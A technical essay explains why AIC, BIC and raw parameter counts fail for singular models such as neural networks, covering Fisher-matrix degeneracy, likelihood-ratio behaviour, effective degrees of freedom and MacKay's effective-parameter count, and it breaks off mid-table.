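# Why AIC, BIC and parameter counts fail for neural networks, and what can replace them

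## What a model selection criterion tries to estimate

A model selection criterion is a score for comparing statistical models fitted to the same data. It is usually the sum of a measure of how badly the model fits and a penalty for the model's flexibility. The best-known criteria are the Akaike information criterion (AIC), whose penalty is proportional to the number of parameters, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), whose penalty also grows with the logarithm of the sample size. Statisticians use them to decide which variables to include in a regression, or how many past values to use in a forecast.

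The penalties in AIC and BIC come from theorems about what happens as data accumulate, and neural networks violate the conditions of those theorems. AIC estimates how well a fitted model will predict new data, while BIC estimates how probable the observed data were under the model before anyone fitted it. A model can do well by one criterion and badly by the other.

### Likelihood, divergence and training loss

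A statistical model is a family of probability distributions $p(x\mid w)$, one for each setting of a vector $w$ of $d$ parameters. A straight line with Gaussian noise of known variance is a model with two parameters, a slope and an intercept. A neural network is also a model. Its parameters are its weights, and its output determines a distribution, such as the probabilities of the next word in a text. Bayesian methods add a prior $\varphi(w)$, a probability distribution over the parameters that describes how plausible each setting is before we see the data.

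Suppose that $n$ observations $X_1,\dots,X_n$ come independently from an unknown distribution $q$. The likelihood of $w$ is the product of the probabilities $p(X_i\mid w)$. Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the $w$ that makes this product largest, or equivalently the $w$ with the lowest training loss

$$L_n(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(X_i\mid w).$$

The expected loss on a fresh observation from $q$ splits into two parts:

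$$L(w) = S + K(w), \qquad K(w)=\int q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x\mid w)}\,dx.$$

Here $S$ is the entropy of $q$, the unpredictability that no model can remove, and $K(w)$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from $q$ to $p(\cdot\mid w)$. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Since $S$ is the same for every model, ranking models by expected loss gives the same order as ranking them by KL divergence.

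Training loss is a biased estimate of expected loss because it is computed on the same data used to fit the parameter. Suppose we estimate the mean of a distribution with variance 1 by averaging ten independent observations. The expected squared distance from this average is 0.9 for each of those ten observations and 1.1 for a new one. From the true mean, it is 1.0 for both. The average is shifted toward the noise in the ten observations, which lowers the expected loss on them by 0.1 and raises it on new observations by the same amount.

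More parameters give more room for this. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, simulated time series in which each value depended on the three before it, then fitted models that used one to fifteen past values. At every sample size from 100 to 3,000, training loss fell with each added past value, so choosing the model with the lowest training loss would always have meant choosing fifteen. Loss on new data was lowest with three.

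### Generalization loss and free energy

The generalization loss of a fitted model is its expected loss on new data from the distribution that produced the training data. This is AIC's target. BIC's target is the free energy, minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood:

$$F_n = -\log \int \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(X_i\mid w)\,\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

Averaging the likelihood over the prior, without any fitting, gives the model's probability for the whole sample. Free energy is the negative log of this probability, so lower is better. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) contrasts free energy with generalization loss in terms of divergence. A low expected free energy means that the model's distribution over entire samples of size $n$ is close to the true one. A low expected generalization loss means that the model's predictive distribution for a single new observation,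 after seeing the sample, is close to the true one.

Nothing in the integral looks like a penalty for complexity. It appears once the marginal likelihood is written as a product of one-step-ahead predictions, which turns the free energy into a sum:

$$F_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(X_i\mid X_1,\dots,X_{i-1}).$$

Each term is the loss from predicting one observation using the earlier ones. The prediction averages $p(X_i\mid w)$ over the posterior, which is the prior reweighted by how well each $w$ fits those earlier observations. Free energy is therefore the total loss from predicting the observations in sequence, starting with only the prior. The expected generalization loss of these Bayesian predictions is the expected value of the next term.

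A coin-toss example shows where the penalty comes from. One model fixes the probability of heads at one half, while the other leaves it free, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Suppose ten tosses alternate between heads and tails, starting with heads. The best-fitting value in the free model is also one half, so at maximum likelihood both models give the sequence probability 1/1024. The free model's marginal likelihood, however, is only 1/2772. It gives the first tail a probability of 1/3, and the last tail, on the tenth toss, a probability of 5/11. Together, these weaker predictions, made before the data had settled the parameter, lower the probability of the sequence by a factor of about 2.7.

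If a model has $d$ parameters to estimate, contains the true distribution and meets the regularity conditions defined below, its expected loss after $k$ observations exceeds the entropy by about $d/(2k)$. Adding up this excess from the first observation to the $n$th gives roughly $\frac{d}{2}\log n$, which is BIC's penalty. The free energy includes this whole sum, while the generalization loss includes only the current excess, which shrinks toward zero. In neural networks, the learning coefficient takes the place of $d/2$.

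### A line against a curve

Because of that history, the two quantities can rank the same two models in opposite orders. For example, suppose the data come from a straight line plus a slight bend, with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The bend term is uncorrelated with the line and scaled to have mean square 1, and its true coefficient is 0.1. One model is the line alone, and the other adds the bend term with a standard normal prior on its coefficient.

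Leaving out the bend raises the expected loss by $0.1^2/2 = 0.005$ per new observation, and estimating its coefficient adds about $1/(2n)$. The curve therefore predicts better once there are more than about 100 observations. At 100 observations, though, the line's expected free energy is still lower by about 1.3, because the curve predicted worse while its coefficient was poorly known. The curve needs about 530 observations to close that gap. At 300 observations, for example, the curve predicts better but the line has the lower expected free energy.

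Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, found the same pattern in real text. They predicted *The Picture of Dorian Gray* character by character with two models, one using the previous character and the other the previous two. The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and built a lead of some 40,000 bits. After that the richer model predicted better, but its total did not catch up until about character 310,000. For the 210,000 characters in between, the marginal likelihood was higher for the simpler model, even though it was by then the worse predictor.

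Either order can be right, depending on the purpose. A forecaster with 300 observations should use the curve. Someone who wants to know whether there is a bend at all has reason to ask for more evidence, because a tiny real effect is hard to tell from chance at that sample size. Ding and colleagues call these two purposes prediction and inference. Their example of inference is medical researchers deciding which genes deserve a costly follow-up experiment. The researchers would waste money if they used a criterion that selects genes with only slight predictive value.

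Even when prediction is the only aim, whether AIC or BIC does better depends on whether the true model is among the candidates and whether there are enough data to identify it. In simulations with 500 observations, Ding and colleagues scored each criterion by dividing the smallest excess loss among the candidates by the excess loss of the model it chose, so that 1 is a perfect score. When the true model was small and among the candidates, BIC averaged 0.99 and AIC 0.78. When no candidate was true, AIC averaged 0.77 and BIC 0.56. AIC also did better, 0.71 against 0.55, when the true model was a candidate but needed ten past values, too many to identify from 500 observations.

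### Regular and singular models

The classical penalties rest on two properties. A model is identifiable if different parameter settings always give different distributions. The Fisher information is the $d\times d$ matrix

$$I(w)_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \log p(X\mid w)}{\partial w_i}\,\frac{\partial \log p(X\mid w)}{\partial w_j}\right],$$

with $X$ distributed according to $p(\cdot\mid w)$. It measures how sharply the log-likelihood responds, on average, to small movements of the parameters. A regular model is identifiable and has an invertible Fisher information matrix at every $w$. Any other model is singular. Watanabe's list of singular models includes neural networks, mixtures of Gaussians and hidden Markov models, and his rule of thumb is that layers or hidden variables make a model singular.

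A network with one hidden layer is enough to show what goes wrong. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, study the function

$$f(x,w) = c + \sum_{i=1}^{H} q_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_i,x\rangle + b_i),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ equals $u$ for positive $u$ and zero otherwise. Each of the $H$ hidden units has input weights $w_i$, a bias $b_i$ and an output weight $q_i$. The statistical model is a Gaussian centered on $f(x,w)$. Different parameters give the same function, and so the same distribution, in at least these ways:

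- **Swapping units.** Exchanging all the parameters of two hidden units only reorders the sum. With five different units there are $5! = 120$ equivalent settings.
- **Rescaling.** Multiplying a unit's input weights and bias by any positive $\alpha$ multiplies its ReLU output by $\alpha$, and dividing $q_i$ by $\alpha$ cancels the change.
- **Idle units.** If $q_i = 0$, the unit contributes nothing, and its input weights and bias can take any values.

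All three break identifiability, but swapping leaves the Fisher matrix alone. For any direction $v$ in parameter space,

$$v^{\top} I(w)\,v = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(v\cdot\nabla_w \log p(X\mid w)\right)^2\right],$$

and this is zero exactly when a small step along $v$ has no first-order effect on the distribution. Rescaling traces out a continuous curve of equivalent settings as $\alpha$ varies. The distribution is constant along the curve, so its derivative in that direction is zero and the matrix has no inverse. An idle unit gives a whole flat region, with the same result. Swapped copies sit at separate points. No small step leads from one to another, and around each of them the loss can still be a proper bowl, curving upward in every direction. (A Fisher matrix can also degenerate without any redundancy: a Gaussian with mean $w^3$ is identifiable, yet its Fisher information is zero at $w=0$.)

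Separate copies with regular neighborhoods add identical peaks to the marginal likelihood integral. Having 120 copies instead of one lowers the free energy by $\log 120$, about 4.8, at any sample size. This doesn't change the part of the penalty that grows with $n$, whereas a continuous family does.

Murfet and colleagues prove that the Fisher matrix of a ReLU network with any number of hidden layers is degenerate whenever at least one hidden weight or bias is nonzero, which is true of any network of interest. Replacing ReLU with a smooth function such as tanh removes the rescaling freedom but not the idle units, which occur precisely where the network has more units than the true function needs.

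### What there is to rank

Ranking candidates by a score works well to the extent that the scores put them in the same order as the quantity that matters. A score can be far from the true value of that quantity and still rank well, provided its error is about the same for every candidate. For neural networks, the candidates may be architectures, trained networks or explanations, and it matters which of these are being ranked.

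An architecture together with a prior is a statistical model in the sense used above, so it has a free energy and, once a training method is fixed, an expected generalization loss. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, warn against using one in place of the other. A diffuse prior can lead to terrible early predictions and a poor marginal likelihood, yet a few observations may be enough to produce an excellent posterior, which is what the network's users care about.

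Two trained networks with the same architecture are two parameter settings of the same model. The marginal likelihood averages over every parameter setting, so it gives both networks the same score. Training loss may not distinguish them either. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that a large network has astronomically many settings that fit the training examples perfectly but disagree wildly on other inputs. Ranking trained networks therefore requires a quantity defined for one parameter setting or its immediate neighborhood.

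The candidates can also be explanations of a network's behavior. One such explanation is a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections proposed as the part that produces a given behavior. The data are then the network's outputs, and the score has to balance how closely the circuit reproduces them against how much of the network it includes. The choice between prediction and inference matters here too, because a circuit may predict the network's outputs on new inputs very well without being the mechanism that produces them.

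## How AIC and BIC are derived, and the step that fails for neural networks

The derivations of AIC and BIC both approximate the loss near its minimum by a quadratic whose curvature is the Fisher information matrix. Both then invert that matrix. In a singular model, the matrix may have no inverse at the point where the derivation needs one.

### AIC

Let $\hat w$ be the maximum-likelihood estimate and $w^*$ the parameter with the lowest expected loss. The training loss $L_n(\hat w)$ is on average lower than the expected loss $L(\hat w)$, so AIC estimates $L(\hat w)$ by adding an estimate of the average difference to $L_n(\hat w)$.

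The derivation begins with two second-order expansions. The gradient of $L$ is zero at $w^*$ and the gradient of $L_n$ is zero at $\hat w$, so neither expansion has a linear term:

$$L(\hat w)\approx L(w^*)+\tfrac12(\hat w-w^*)^{\top}A\,(\hat w-w^*),$$

$$L_n(w^*)\approx L_n(\hat w)+\tfrac12(\hat w-w^*)^{\top}A\,(\hat w-w^*).$$

Here $A$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ at $w^*$, and with enough data $L_n$ has nearly the same one. Since $w^*$ does not depend on the sample, $L_n(w^*)$ equals $L(w^*)$ on average. Adding the two lines and taking expectations gives

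$$\mathbb{E}[L(\hat w)-L_n(\hat w)]\approx\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat w-w^*)^{\top}A\,(\hat w-w^*)\right].$$

Half of this gap is the drop in loss on the training data and half is the rise on new data, as in the earlier example of a mean estimated from ten observations.

It remains to find how far $\hat w$ strays from $w^*$. Near $w^*$ the gradient of the training loss is roughly linear, so $0=\nabla L_n(\hat w)\approx\nabla L_n(w^*)+A(\hat w-w^*)$. Solving for the error requires the inverse:

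$$\hat w-w^*\approx -A^{-1}\,\nabla L_n(w^*)\qquad\text{(AIC inverts the matrix here)}.$$

The gradient $\nabla L_n(w^*)$ is an average of $n$ independent terms with mean zero. By the central limit theorem it is approximately Gaussian with covariance $B/n$, where $B$ is the covariance of a single term. The estimate is then approximately Gaussian too, with covariance $A^{-1}BA^{-1}/n$, and the gap becomes $\mathrm{tr}(BA^{-1})/n$.

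If the model contains the true distribution, $A$ and $B$ both equal the Fisher information matrix. Their product $BA^{-1}$ is then the identity, its trace is $d$, and the gap is $d/n$. Multiplying by $2n$, a convention, gives

$$\mathrm{AIC}=2nL_n(\hat w)+2d.$$

If the model is wrong, $A$ and $B$ differ. The Takeuchi information criterion (TIC) keeps the trace and uses $2\,\mathrm{tr}(BA^{-1})$ as the penalty. For example, if a model estimates a mean and assumes variance 1 when the variance is really 4, then $A=1$ and $B=4$, so this one parameter counts as four. *Network Information Criterion* (Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari, 1994) similarly extends AIC to wrong models and general losses, to choose the number of hidden units in a neural network. This removes the assumption that the model is true, but it still relies on a Gaussian estimate. *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*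 (Amari, Park and Ozeki, 2006) states that this standard theory does not hold when the true parameter is at a singularity.

### BIC

BIC starts from the marginal likelihood, the integral of $e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)$ over all parameters. With much data, nearly all of the integral comes from near $\hat w$. The Laplace approximation expands $L_n$ to second order there, with $A_n$ the matrix of its second derivatives, and holds the prior constant:

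$$\int e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw\approx e^{-nL_n(\hat w)}\varphi(\hat w)\int e^{-\frac n2(w-\hat w)^{\top}A_n(w-\hat w)}\,dw.$$

The last integral is that of a Gaussian with covariance $(nA_n)^{-1}$:

$$\left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)^{d/2}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\det A_n}}\qquad\text{(BIC inverts the matrix here)}.$$

Taking minus the logarithm of the whole expression gives the free energy:

$$F_n\approx nL_n(\hat w)+\frac d2\log n-\frac d2\log 2\pi+\frac12\log\det A_n-\log\varphi(\hat w).$$

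In a regular model the last three terms stay bounded as $n$ grows. Dropping them and doubling the rest gives $\mathrm{BIC}=2nL_n(\hat w)+d\log n$.

Each parameter adds $\frac12\log n$ to the free energy because the Gaussian narrows in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ in every direction. A direction in which the likelihood never narrows should add nothing, but BIC includes the same penalty for it.

### One hidden unit with nothing to fit

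The smallest network that shows the failure has one hidden unit and two parameters:

$$y=a\tanh(bx)+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

Suppose that the true output is zero, so that $y$ is pure noise. The derivative of the network's output is $\tanh(bx)$ with respect to $a$ and $ax\,\mathrm{sech}^2(bx)$ with respect to $b$, where $\mathrm{sech}^2$ is the derivative of $\tanh$. The Fisher information matrix is therefore

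$$I(a,b)=\mathbb{E}\begin{pmatrix}\tanh^2(bx) & ax\tanh(bx)\,\mathrm{sech}^2(bx)\\ ax\tanh(bx)\,\mathrm{sech}^2(bx) & a^2x^2\,\mathrm{sech}^4(bx)\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every setting with $ab=0$ gives the true distribution. With $a$ plotted horizontally and $b$ vertically, these settings form a cross made of the two axes. On the vertical axis away from the origin, where $a=0$ and $b\neq0$, only the top-left entry of the matrix is nonzero, so the rank is 1. The data can determine $a$ there, but $b$ has no effect. On the horizontal axis away from the origin, only the bottom-right entry is nonzero, and the rank is again 1. At the origin, every entry is zero and the rank is 0. Off the cross, the matrix has full rank.

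The expected loss has a valley along each axis. The valley walls become gentler toward the origin, where the loss is flat to second order and rises only in proportion to $a^2b^2$, so no quadratic bowl can match its shape. At a point $(0,b)$ on the vertical axis, the Gaussian in both derivations would have variance $1/(n\,\mathbb{E}\tanh^2(bx))$ in the $a$ direction and $1/(n\cdot0)$ in the $b$ direction. Because the Gaussian is infinitely wide in the $b$ direction, the Laplace approximation to the marginal likelihood is infinite, although the true value cannot exceed the maximized likelihood.

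In practice the fitted values almost never land exactly on the cross, so a computer can usually invert the matrix, but the result is still misleading. When the truth is zero, $\hat a$ is typically about $1/\sqrt n$ in size, so the information about $b$ in the whole sample, which is proportional to $n\hat a^2$, stays about the same as $n$ grows. The calculated uncertainty in $b$ therefore does not shrink, but the derivation of BIC's penalty relies on it shrinking as $1/\sqrt n$. On the free-energy scale, that penalty is $\log n$ for the two parameters, while the leading term of the correct penalty is $\frac12\log n$.

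### The likelihood ratio loses its limit

AIC's failure is easiest to see in the likelihood-ratio statistic,

$$\Lambda_n=2n\left[L_n(w^*)-L_n(\hat w)\right],$$

which measures how much better the fitted parameter does on the training data than the best possible one. In a regular model that contains the truth, $\Lambda_n$ approaches a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, whose mean is $d$.

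In the tanh example, we can fix $b$ and fit only $a$. This is linear regression on the single variable $\tanh(bx)$, and it gives a likelihood ratio of $U_n(b)^2$, where

$$U_n(b)=\frac{\sum_i y_i\tanh(bx_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i\tanh^2(bx_i)}}$$

has a standard normal distribution. Fitting $b$ as well means choosing the value that matches the noise best, so $\Lambda_n$ is the supremum of $U_n(b)^2$ over all $b$. Amari and colleagues derive the same form for singular models more generally. For networks with one hidden unit and a true output of zero, they show that the mean of this supremum takes the place of $d$ in the gap between training loss and expected loss.

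The supremum can be smaller than the parameter count. As $b$ grows, $\tanh(bx)$ changes from nearly a straight line to nearly a step at zero. If the inputs are normally distributed, the two shapes have a correlation of 0.8, so being able to choose between them improves the fit only a little. The mean of the supremum is roughly 1.5, compared with AIC's count of 2, so AIC's penalty is slightly too large for this tiny network.

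Adding a bias to the hidden unit and a constant to the output reverses the direction of the error. The step can now be anywhere, including in the tail of the inputs, where it affects only a few observations. Steps that cut off very different numbers of observations are affected by nearly independent noise, and the largest of $m$ independent squared normals is about $2\log m$. In *Likelihood Ratio of Unidentifiable Models and Multilayer Neural Networks*, Fukumizu (2003) proves that for networks of this kind, with one input and weights of any size, a single redundant hidden unit makes $\Lambda_n$ exceed any fixed bound as $n$ grows.

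How fast it grows depends on the model. Fukumizu's proof generalizes an argument that Hartigan made in 1985 for mixtures of two Gaussians fitted to data from a single Gaussian. Hartigan conjectured growth of order $\log\log n$, which others later proved. The same rate applies to a network with a single step unit and a true output of zero. This fits the tail picture, because if each step cuts off half as many observations as the last, there is room for only about $m = \log n$ steps, and $\log m$ is then $\log\log n$. Growth is faster with two redundant units, because the difference between two steps is a bump, and the number of narrow bumps that fit side by side across the range of inputs can grow as a power of $n$. Fukumizu obtains a lower bound of order $\log n$ for this case.

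$\Lambda_n$ stops growing if the weights are restricted to a suitable closed and bounded set. Rynkiewicz (2010) proves in *Asymptotic law of likelihood ratio for multilayer perceptron models* that it then converges to the supremum of a squared Gaussian process. This limit isn't chi-squared, and it depends on the set of weights allowed.

### Which way the criteria err

For networks with biases and large weights, AIC's penalty is too small. AIC prefers a larger model whenever the likelihood ratio statistic exceeds twice the number of added parameters. In a regular model, AIC accepts one useless parameter about 16% of the time, at any large sample size. If $\Lambda_n$ grows without bound, the probability of accepting a useless hidden unit approaches one. *On the Problem in Model Selection of Neural Network Regression in Overrealizable Scenario* (Hagiwara, 2002) reaches the same conclusion by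 analyzing training and generalization error. Networks with more units than they need have lower training error and higher generalization error than regular models, so the gap between them that AIC has to correct is wider.

This applies to maximum likelihood. Averaging predictions over the posterior instead can reverse the sign again. Amari and colleagues calculate that, with a uniform prior on the output weight and a true output of zero, a one-unit network has an excess loss of $1/(2n)$ regardless of its number of inputs, whereas AIC's parameter count would rise with each input.

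BIC's penalty is too large for estimating the free energy of singular models. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) notes that the marginal likelihood of these models has a penalty smaller than $\frac d2\log n$. Murfet and colleagues point out that BIC would almost never select a deep network, because its parameter count $d$ is so large, but that this case against deep networks relies on a Laplace approximation that does not apply.

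BIC is better justified as a way of finding the true number of hidden units. *Consistent estimation of the architecture of multilayer perceptrons* (Rynkiewicz, 2008) proves that, with bounded weights, BIC finds the right number as $n$ tends to infinity. The proof needs only that the penalty for an extra unit grows without limit while becoming negligible relative to $n$, so a larger penalty than necessary doesn't change the result in the limit. AIC's penalty fails this condition because it doesn't grow. With unbounded weights, Rynkiewicz takes Fukumizu's $\log n$ result to mean that BIC is no longer consistent. This goes slightly further than the theorem, which gives the growth of the likelihood ratio only up to an unknown constant. If that constant is small, BIC's penalty could still outgrow the likelihood ratio, so the theorem removes the guarantee of consistency but doesn't rule consistency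 out.

Satoh and Nakano (2017), in *How New Information Criteria WAIC and WBIC Worked for MLP Model Selection*, tested both criteria on two artificial data sets from networks with 20 hidden units, each with 800 training examples. They compared networks of up to 24 hidden units, trained by two methods. One method started from new random weights at each size, and the other built each network from the solution one unit smaller. The table gives the number of hidden units at which each quantity was lowest.

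| Data set and training method | AIC | BIC | Error on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, fresh starts | 24 | 18 | 20 |
| 5 inputs, built up | 24 | 19 | 18 |
| 10 inputs, fresh starts | 23 | 22 | 24 |
| 10 inputs, built up | 24 | 21 | 23 |

Satoh and Nakano judge the criteria by how close they come to 20, the true number of hidden units, and conclude that AIC's penalty is probably too small. But AIC is meant to minimize loss on new data. By that standard, it chose networks that were too large for the 5-input data and came within one unit of the best choice for the 10-input data. BIC stayed within two units of the true number in all four cases, which is respectable given that its derivation does not apply. Two data sets are too few to support firm conclusions, and the small noise (a standard deviation of 0.02) makes useful hidden units easy to detect.

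### More parameters than training outputs

The tanh network is singular even with two parameters and a million observations. Large networks also often have more parameters than there are numbers to fit, which would be a problem even if the networks were regular.

Suppose a network with $d$ parameters has $m$ outputs for each of $n$ training examples, and training minimizes half the mean squared error. Write $r_{ik}$ for the residual on output $k$ of example $i$, and $G$ for the $nm\times d$ matrix of derivatives of all the outputs with respect to all the parameters. The matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, its Hessian, is

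$$\nabla^2L_n(w)=\frac1n\,G^{\top}G-\frac1n\sum_{i,k}r_{ik}\,\nabla^2f_k(x_i,w).$$

At a solution that fits every training output exactly, all the residuals are zero and only $G^{\top}G/n$ remains. Its rank cannot exceed $nm$, the number of rows of $G$. At least $d-nm$ of its eigenvalues are therefore zero. A network with a million parameters, fitted exactly to 10,000 examples with ten outputs each, has at least 900,000 directions in which the training loss has no curvature. Both derivations need the inverse of this matrix or a good approximation to it, and here there is none. (A classifier trained on log loss approaches zero loss only as its outputs grow without limit, and the curvature then fades away in every direction.)

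AIC and BIC can also fail for regular models. A linear regression with 1,000 independent inputs and known noise variance is regular, and its Fisher information matrix is invertible. But with only 100 observations, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly. All models that fit exactly have the same training loss, so AIC and BIC rank them by parameter count alone, and the smallest always ranks best. Yet loss on new data can fall again as a model grows past the point of exact fit, a pattern known as double descent.

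Nor does the trouble begin only at exact fit. The theorems behind AIC and BIC hold $d$ fixed while $n$ tends to infinity. For linear regression with normally distributed inputs and noise variance 1, the gap between expected and training loss has an exact formula,

$$\frac12\left(\frac dn+\frac{d}{n-d-1}\right),$$

where AIC uses $d/n$. With 1,000 observations and 10 parameters the two agree to within 1%. With 500 parameters the gap is 0.75 and AIC's correction is 0.50. With 900 parameters the gap is 5.0 and the correction is 0.9. The matrix is invertible in all three cases, but at 900 parameters the large-sample limit no longer describes the situation.

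BIC has the same problem in another form. In a direction that the data leave undetermined, the posterior is as wide as the prior, whatever prior was chosen. The prior terms that BIC drops as negligible then determine that direction's whole contribution to the marginal likelihood, so the direction doesn't add the $\frac12\log n$ penalty that BIC counts for each parameter.

### Deleting the redundant parameters

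Removing the redundant parameters and counting the rest works for some kinds of redundancy. For example, fixing the length of each ReLU unit's vector of input weights removes its rescaling freedom, which lowers the count by one per unit.

Surplus hidden units are harder to remove because we don't know how many units the true function needs, which is what we use the criterion to find. Any list of candidates that goes beyond that number includes singular models, in which the smaller network occupies part of the larger one's parameter space, like the cross in the tanh example. A surplus unit can also be active. If two hidden units have the same input weights, only the sum of their output weights affects the function, so one is surplus even though neither looks redundant by itself.

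If the true function instead uses every unit, some of them only slightly, the Fisher matrix is invertible and the classical formulas hold once there are enough data, but that can take a very large sample. Let the true values in the tanh example be $a=0.05$ and $b=1$, with standard normal inputs. At 1,000 observations, the inverse Fisher matrix gives $b$ a standard error of about 4, so the Gaussian approximation extends far across the line $b=0$, where the loss is far from quadratic. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 would take about 270,000 observations.

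In *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, Watanabe and Amari (2002) analyzed Bayesian prediction in this in-between region. Their model is $y=\sum_{j=1}^{N}ab_je_j(x)$ plus noise, where the $e_j$ are fixed, uncorrelated functions. Replacing each product $ab_j$ with a single coefficient turns it into ordinary regression with $N$ parameters and an excess loss of $N/(2n)$. This replacement is the deletion recommended in the reply. Watanabe and Amari found that the original version behaves differently, and that the difference depends on the strength $t$ of the true signal, scaled so that $t^2/2$ is the signal's total contribution to the expected log-likelihood of the sample.

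When $t=0$, the coefficient that replaces $N$ is 1, whatever $N$ is. It approaches $N$ only as $t$ becomes large. With $N=2$ it rises above 2 once $t$ passes 2.8, so the singularity makes prediction worse there. With $N \geq 4$ it stays below $N$. Training loss and generalization loss are also no longer symmetric, so adding a fixed correction to the first no longer gives the second. Counting parameters is nearly right when $t$ is large. With $N=6$ and $t=10$, for example, the large-$t$ formula gives a coefficient of about 5.85.

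The parameter count therefore fails for units whose total contribution to the log-likelihood is small, up to perhaps a few dozen. *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it*, a critique of the theory of singular models, objects that a slight change in the true function destroys an exact singularity, and that real data rarely come from a function that a smaller network matches exactly. Watanabe and Amari start from the same observation, but their calculation shows that the classical formulas still fail when the true function is only close to a singularity. More data will move any particular weak unit out of the range where the count fails, but will also bring in still weaker effects, which a larger network has room to fit.

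## Why counting effective parameters does not repair the penalty

Statisticians have proposed several "effective" parameter counts that could replace the raw count in AIC or BIC. All of them equal $d$ in ordinary linear regression with more observations than parameters. Some measure how strongly the fitted model responds to its training labels. These describe prediction error, but they have problems when a network fits its data exactly. Others measure how sharply the loss curves around the fitted parameters, which can change even when the network's behavior does not.

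### How far each label moves its own prediction

Many regression methods predict with weighted sums of the training labels, $\hat y = Sy$, where the smoothing matrix $S$ depends on the inputs but not on the labels. The diagonal entry $S_{ii}$ is the distance that the prediction for example $i$ moves when its own label moves by one unit. The trace of $S$ adds up these distances. For least squares with $d$ inputs the trace is $d$. For a method that averages the labels of the $k$ nearest examples, each label has weight $1/k$ in its own prediction, so the trace is $n/k$. Ridge regression adds $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|w\|^2$ to half the sum of squared errors to keep the coefficients small, and its trace is

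$$\mathrm{tr}(S)=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $X^{\top}X$ and $X$ is the matrix of inputs.

Effective parameters can be counted in more than one way, even in linear models. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) lists $\mathrm{tr}(SS^{\top})$ and $\mathrm{tr}(2S-SS^{\top})$ as alternatives to the trace $\mathrm{tr}(S)$. All three agree for least squares but differ for ridge regression, where a direction with $\lambda=\alpha$ counts as 0.5 of a parameter by $\mathrm{tr}(S)$, 0.25 by $\mathrm{tr}(SS^{\top})$ and 0.75 by $\mathrm{tr}(2S-SS^{\top})$.

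A neural network has no fixed smoothing matrix, because changing the labels changes the learned features too. The statisticians Bradley Efron and Jianming Ye extended the trace to such cases by measuring sensitivity to the labels directly. If each label is $f(x_i)$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the degrees of freedom of a fitting procedure are

$$\mathrm{df}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}\left(y_i,\hat f(x_i)\right).$$

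If we draw new labels at the same inputs, the squared error on them exceeds the training error on average by exactly $2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{df}/n$, whatever the fitting procedure. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) restates this result, which is due to Efron. With noise variance 1 and half the squared error as the loss, the gap is $\mathrm{df}/n$, which is AIC's correction with $\mathrm{df}$ in place of $d$. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and doesn't invert a matrix, so it also holds for singular models.

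The earlier tanh unit, whose true output is zero, shows the improvement. Least squares leaves residuals uncorrelated with the fitted values, so the unit's degrees of freedom equal the mean of the supremum that replaced AIC's count, which is about 1.5. The degrees of freedom rise toward 2 when the unit has a strong signal to fit. They therefore depend on both the fitting procedure and the data source, and must be estimated for each problem.

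*Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom* (Zhou and Landsittel, 2026) estimates the degrees of freedom of networks with one hidden layer and yes-or-no labels by flipping labels, retraining, and recording how far the predictions move. One set of simulations used 200 observations, ten hidden units and labels unrelated to the inputs. With two binary inputs, the network had 41 parameters but only 3.7 degrees of freedom, because two binary inputs have only four combinations and the network could make at most four different predictions. With eight continuous inputs, it had 101 parameters and 178 degrees of freedom. A network's degrees of freedom can exceed its parameter count when it can choose among many shapes to match the noise, as the unbounded likelihood ratios in the last section suggest. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights like the one in ridge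 regression, lowered the degrees of freedom from 178 to 116.

Such estimates require a lot of computation. Flipping one label at a time for 200 observations, and repeating this 100 times to average out random variation in training, takes 20,000 fits for a single data set. Zhou and Landsittel also tested a faster scheme that flips up to 20 labels at once, and its results agreed closely with those from flipping one at a time.

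Interpolation is a bigger problem for effective parameter counts than the computation they require. If the network fits every training label exactly, then $\hat f(x_i)=y_i$, and the covariance formula gives $\mathrm{df}=n$. This value is correct for estimating error on new labels at the training inputs, since all interpolating models make the same predictions there and so have the same error. But it doesn't help us choose between these models, which can still differ enormously at new inputs.

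### Counting the directions that the data determine

David MacKay's count, from his work on Bayesian neural networks in the early 1990s, applies the ridge formula to the Hessian of the loss. Take a Gaussian prior with variance $1/\alpha$ in every direction, so that $\alpha$ is its precision, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the total training loss $nL_n$. If the loss is quadratic, the posterior variance along the $i$th eigenvector is $1/(\lambda_i+\alpha)$. The data have then removed a fraction

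$$1-\frac{\alpha}{\lambda_i+\alpha}=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha}$$

of the prior variance. Summing these fractions gives the number of directions that the data have determined. A steep direction contributes nearly 1 and a flat one nearly 0.

The total depends on $\alpha$. Here is the calculation for a model with four parameters:

| Eigenvalue | Contribution at α = 1 | Contribution at α = 0.01 |
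|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.999 |
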